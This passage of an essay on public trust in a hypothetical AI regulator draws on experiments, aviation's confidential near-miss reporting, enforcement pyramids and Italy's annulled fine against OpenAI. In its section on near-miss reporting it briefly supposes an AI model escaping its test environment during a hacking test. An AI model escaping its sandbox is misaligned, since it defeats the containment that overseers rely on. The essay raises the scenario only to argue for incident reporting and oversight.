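The experiment is weaker evidence for explaining decisions than it first appears. Across the three regulators, people who learned only what the regulator had decided trusted it about as much as people who also learned how or why. Hearing that the regulator had acted seems to have raised trust on its own. For the school regulator, though, giving reasons raised trust more than the other kinds of openness did. Participants also rated that decision as the hardest of the three, perhaps because a fine on a school takes money away from its pupils. Reasons may matter most when a decision obviously harms people the regulator is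 supposed to protect.

An AI regulator probably has more in common with the financial regulator. Only 28% of participants had a reasonable idea of what the financial regulator did, compared with 59% for schools, and the researchers suspect that openness has less effect in abstract, technical fields. Two experiments in *Latent transparency and trust in government* were no more encouraging. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020) got results that went against their expectations, and concluded that the popular belief that openness creates trust needs more scrutiny.

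What an agency says after a failure has a clearer effect. Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025), in *Damage control*, gave 1,568 Danes news stories in which lax regulation had hurt people. In one story, pesticides on broccoli had poisoned people, and in another, hackers had taken patients' data from an unsecured hospital server. Depending on the version, the regulator then stayed silent, made an excuse, justified its conduct, apologised or promised a specific remedy.

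Justifications and promises worked best. Each beat silence in two of the three fields, though not the same two. Taking responsibility did no better than admitting there was a problem, which fits the trust game in which a promise helped and an apology did not. But in most cases even the best replies left trust no higher than in a control group whose story did not mention the regulator's reply. When a reporter calls, the invented agency should say what it will change and by when, but it shouldn't expect a good statement to undo the damage from the failure.

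### Warning early or waiting for proof

When a developer is responsible for a failure, the agency has to decide how soon to warn the public. Suppose that over two years it receives ten signals that a model may be dangerous, and only one is correct. Staff can issue a warning immediately or wait a month for proof, but by then the real danger will have caused harm.

Suppose also that a miss reduces trust by 20 units, the first false alarm by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and so on, as people lose patience. Warning about all ten signals produces nine false alarms, which reduce trust by 45 units, while waiting reduces it by 20. A quick test that weeded out six of the nine false signals would cut the loss from false alarms to 6 units. Even if the test had a 10% chance of wrongly dismissing the real danger, the average total loss would be only 8 units.

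With these figures, the agency can accept up to five false alarms for each miss it avoids, because five cause a loss of 15 units and six a loss of 21. The figures are invented and matter less than the conclusion that better testing helps more than being bolder or more cautious about issuing warnings, because an agency that can't tell real signals from false ones will do badly whether it warns often or rarely.

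The evidence conflicts on how much trust an agency loses by overreacting. In the nuclear experiment, one open false alarm raised trust, so the first might do no harm. But Aleksovska and colleagues also tested a version of their financial story in which the regulator had been too strict. When the regulator didn't reply, average trust was 3.41 out of 7 after excessive strictness and 3.38 after laxity, so there is no sign that Danes gave their financial regulator credit for erring on the side of caution. After excessive strictness, none of the replies tested worked better than silence, so an agency that overreacts may struggle to regain trust through its public response.

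Waiting carries a risk that the calculation leaves out. If the danger is real and people learn that the agency had the signal for a month, they will see both a miss and a cover-up, even if staff were honestly checking. The agency can avoid this by announcing that it is checking. In its first notice, it could say which model staff are examining, how likely they think a problem is, what users should do in the meantime and when it will report the result. The vaccine pauses suggest that a short, explained interruption does little measurable harm, and in the road-salting experiment people made better decisions when a warning included a probability.

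A developer can lose customers over an early notice even if its model turns out to be safe. The agency should therefore name a model only when knowing the name would help users, and publish any all-clear as prominently as the notice.

### Confidential reports of near misses

An agency can't warn anyone about dangers it never hears of. American aviation faced this problem in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

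The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends in a voluntary report of something that went wrong or nearly did.
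2. NASA's analysts may call the person for details. They then remove names and other identifying facts.
3. They alert the FAA and others to any urgent hazard, and add reports to a database that anyone can search.
4. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years.

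The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. After a near miss, aviation publishes the lesson but keeps the reporter's identity secret. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

The invented agency could divide AI incidents in the same way. Developers would have to report actual harm, and the agency would publish those reports after any urgent security fix. Engineers could report near misses, such as a model that escaped its test environment but damaged nothing, to a separate body with no power to impose fines. This would help cover near misses that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out because it depends on the harm done.

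Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI incident reports than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, and many altitude errors are similar. If only six companies train the most advanced models, a detailed account of a model's escape during a hacking test practically identifies the company, and perhaps the team. The receiving body could publish reports in batches every six months and leave out technical details, although batching would delay the lessons.

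Confidential reports can also damage trust later. If a model caused serious harm and people discovered that engineers had reported the same weakness a year before, the body that received the report would look like the managers who hid a miss. It would need to publish a rule in advance for when a report triggers a public warning, for example whenever outsiders could suffer harm and can protect themselves. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because people differ in how readily they report. Few if any studies have tested whether NASA's system raised public trust in the FAA, so the case for copying it rests on safety.

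### Guidance, a clear case or a big case

Sooner or later some developer will break the rules. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators arrange their sanctions in a pyramid, with the mildest at the wide base, because most cases should end near the bottom. Officials start with advice and persuasion. If a company doesn't respond, they move up to warning letters, then fines, then prosecution, and finally suspension or loss of its licence. If it starts to cooperate, they move back down.

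Ayres and Braithwaite reasoned that some companies want to obey, others obey only when it is profitable, and an inspector can't tell them apart in advance. Punishing every company first wastes money and turns the willing ones hostile, while never punishing any lets the calculating ones break the rules whenever it is profitable. Starting gently and escalating against those who refuse separates the two groups, but only if companies believe that the regulator will use its harshest penalties if necessary.

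The approach resembles tit-for-tat, a strategy in repeated games in which a player first cooperates and then copies the other player's last move. Eiser and White cite research in which it did better than refusing to cooperate again after a single betrayal, and they suggest that people who think this way can regain trust. Europe's rules for AI developers contain a mild version. Christoph notes that companies that sign the EU's code of practice can expect more trust from the Commission, while those that don't can expect more requests for information.

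Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, two British scholars of regulation, objected in 2008 that escalating enforcement one step at a time is a poor response to a potentially catastrophic risk. A regulator that finds a model helping people make a biological weapon shouldn't begin with a letter of advice. Gradual escalation suits the invented agency's cases about paperwork, testing standards and late reports, but an immediate danger calls for an emergency order.

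The Dutch experiment by Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues gives some idea of how the public sees the enforcement ladder. Participants generally agreed more with the sanction than with the second chance, except those who read about schools. But they had all read that the organisation got a second chance first, so they may have approved of punishing it for wasting that chance. The experiment did not test a sanction without a prior warning.

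When a regulator relies on guidance alone, the public sees little of its work. Portugal's data protection authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines totalling €47,000, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026). The authority may have solved many problems quietly, but observers, and companies deciding how seriously to take its letters, could easily mistake that record for weakness.

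A large contested case is visible at once, but it is unlikely to finish within the agency's first two years, and the agency may never collect the fine. The campaign group noyb says that by September 2025 Ireland's data protection authority had collected only 0.6% of the fines it had imposed on major companies, with billions still under appeal. Large cases can also fail because of the regulator's mistakes. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine on Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed Amazon's fault or whether the fine was proportionate.

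### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used both an emergency order and a large fine against OpenAI. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also affected subscribers' payment information, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Ten days later the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data, and the company shut off access to ChatGPT in Italy.

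On 11 April the Garante published a list of changes OpenAI had to make. Its notice, *ChatGPT*, gave the company until 30 April to comply, and service resumed on 28 April. Within weeks OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. The Cross-Border Data Forum's analysis, though sceptical of Europe's record on AI fines, credits the block with forcing these changes.

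The fine came much later, in November 2024, when the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The regulator said that OpenAI had trained its models without identifying a legal basis for using personal data, had failed to notify it of the March 2023 breach, and had not carried out an earlier information campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described the penalty as the first on generative AI under the EU's privacy law.

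OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, and on 18 March 2026 the court in Rome annulled the whole decision on the first of them (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under EU privacy law, a company that operates across borders normally answers to the authority of the country where it has its main European base. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT. It set up an Irish company four days after the data breach, and the Irish authority recognised that company as OpenAI's European base in February 2024, nine months before the Italian fine.

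The Garante had sent Ireland the file on the breach it considered still under way and kept the files on those it considered finished. The court rejected that division because a judge would have to examine the details of each breach before knowing which authority could examine it, and companies couldn't predict which authority they would answer to. It relied on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which held that an unfinished case moves with the company's base until some authority makes a final decision. The court made no finding on whether OpenAI had broken the law, and it split the legal costs because the question was new.

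ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations against OpenAI. But *Establish, Then Escape?* argues that Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before the company had a base there, in which case nobody could punish it. If that is right, a foreign developer under investigation could escape punishment by opening a European office before the decision.

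The block succeeded where the fine failed because it was quick and reversible, and it came with a list of conditions for lifting it, so OpenAI gained more by complying than by going to court. The Rome ruling also left this power intact, since the court noted that national authorities can still take urgent temporary measures to protect people's rights. But Italians lost access for four weeks, including those who would happily have accepted the risk.

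Nobody seems to have measured trust in the Garante before and after either decision. The Garante lost through an error of legal judgment rather than dishonesty, and the accountant experiment suggests people forgive such errors fairly easily. But the risk was foreseeable, because other national authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland. Headlines about the annulled fine may also lead readers to believe that the court found OpenAI innocent. An AI regulator should therefore ask independent lawyers to challenge its jurisdiction before it announces its first big case, particularly where the law is unsettled, as European law is on models under test.

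The Garante's smaller cases are a better model for the invented agency's first fine. In July 2026 the Garante fined the operator of the chatbot Character.AI €158,000, according to Borsa Italiana (2026). Among other breaches, the company had been late in writing a required risk assessment and in appointing an EU representative. An authority can prove such delays from documents, which leaves a court little room to disagree.

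But if the agency fines only small companies, people may conclude that it is afraid of large ones. The best first target is a clear breach by a major developer, such as a missing safety report or a missed deadline. The agency could publish its guidance in the first months, ask every major developer for the same documents, give latecomers one public deadline, and fine whoever misses it. This process follows the ladder and can finish within two years. Meanwhile, staff can prepare the harder case without staking the agency's reputation on it. An early success also matters because, in laboratory studies, early breaches of trust do lasting damage.

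### Being trustworthy and being trusted

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill would object to much of this reasoning. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC lectures, and in later talks, she argued, like the advocates of calibrated trust, that institutions are wrong to aim for more trust. They should instead try to be trustworthy and give people evidence to judge whether they are. She also doubted that publishing more information achieves this by itself, because people can't check most of it and openness doesn't prevent deception.

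An agency can often be honest and protect its reputation with the same act, such as admitting a mistake that will probably come out. In other cases, the two aims require different acts.

| Situation | An agency that wants to be trusted | An agency that wants to deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| A serious mistake that will almost certainly stay hidden | Hides it | Admits it |
| A worrying signal after five false alarms | Keeps quiet to protect its reputation | Warns people if the danger justifies it |
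| Two companies with the same breach, one of them unpopular | Fines the unpopular one | Treats them alike |
| A failure with no good excuse | Offers a justification, because justifications work | Says that it has none |
| A public that thinks the agency's tests cover every danger | Leaves the impression alone | Publishes what it did not test |

O'Neill is right about every row, and the disclosure calculation shows why her objection matters. By that calculation alone, managers should hide a mistake when the chance of exposure is low enough. It helps predict when they will be tempted to do so, but it doesn't justify hiding the mistake.

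Trust still matters, because a trustworthy agency can fail if nobody believes it. Its warning about a dangerous model protects only the people who act on it. The experiments can help an honest agency decide how to explain itself, but not what to disclose. For example, the Danish study suggests that an agency should announce a remedy after a failure, which is honest if the agency intends to carry it out.

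Publishing more may not help people judge whom to trust. Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen (2018), in *Linking Decision-Making Procedures to Decision Acceptance and Citizen Voice*, found that people were least inclined to oppose a decision when the process was fair and open. When the process was unfair, openness did not make them more inclined to object. If that is typical, an unfair regulator can publish more without provoking more opposition.

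Publishing information about companies can also raise trust in them, whether or not they deserve it. *Regulators as guardians of trust*, an experiment with 5,303 people, tested 12 ways for regulators to publish information about the companies they oversee. Its full title describes the benefit for trust as contingent and modest. An AI regulator's reports could make people somewhat more comfortable with AI companies, which would be harmful if the regulator's tests were poor.

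So the public needs somebody with the time and skill to check the regulator on its behalf, as the Rome court checked the Garante. An outside auditor could do this for the invented agency and would also give it a stronger reason to disclose its mistakes. Suppose the auditor opened a random 30% of the agency's case files every year and published any mistake that the agency had hidden. If exposure damages the agency's reputation four times as much as admission does, a manager who cared only about that reputation would admit a mistake whenever the chance of exposure was above 25%, and so would admit the same mistakes as an honest manager. If exposure does only twice as much damage, the auditor would have to open more than half the files. The auditor can find only what staff have written down, so the agency would also need to protect employees who report what the files leave out.
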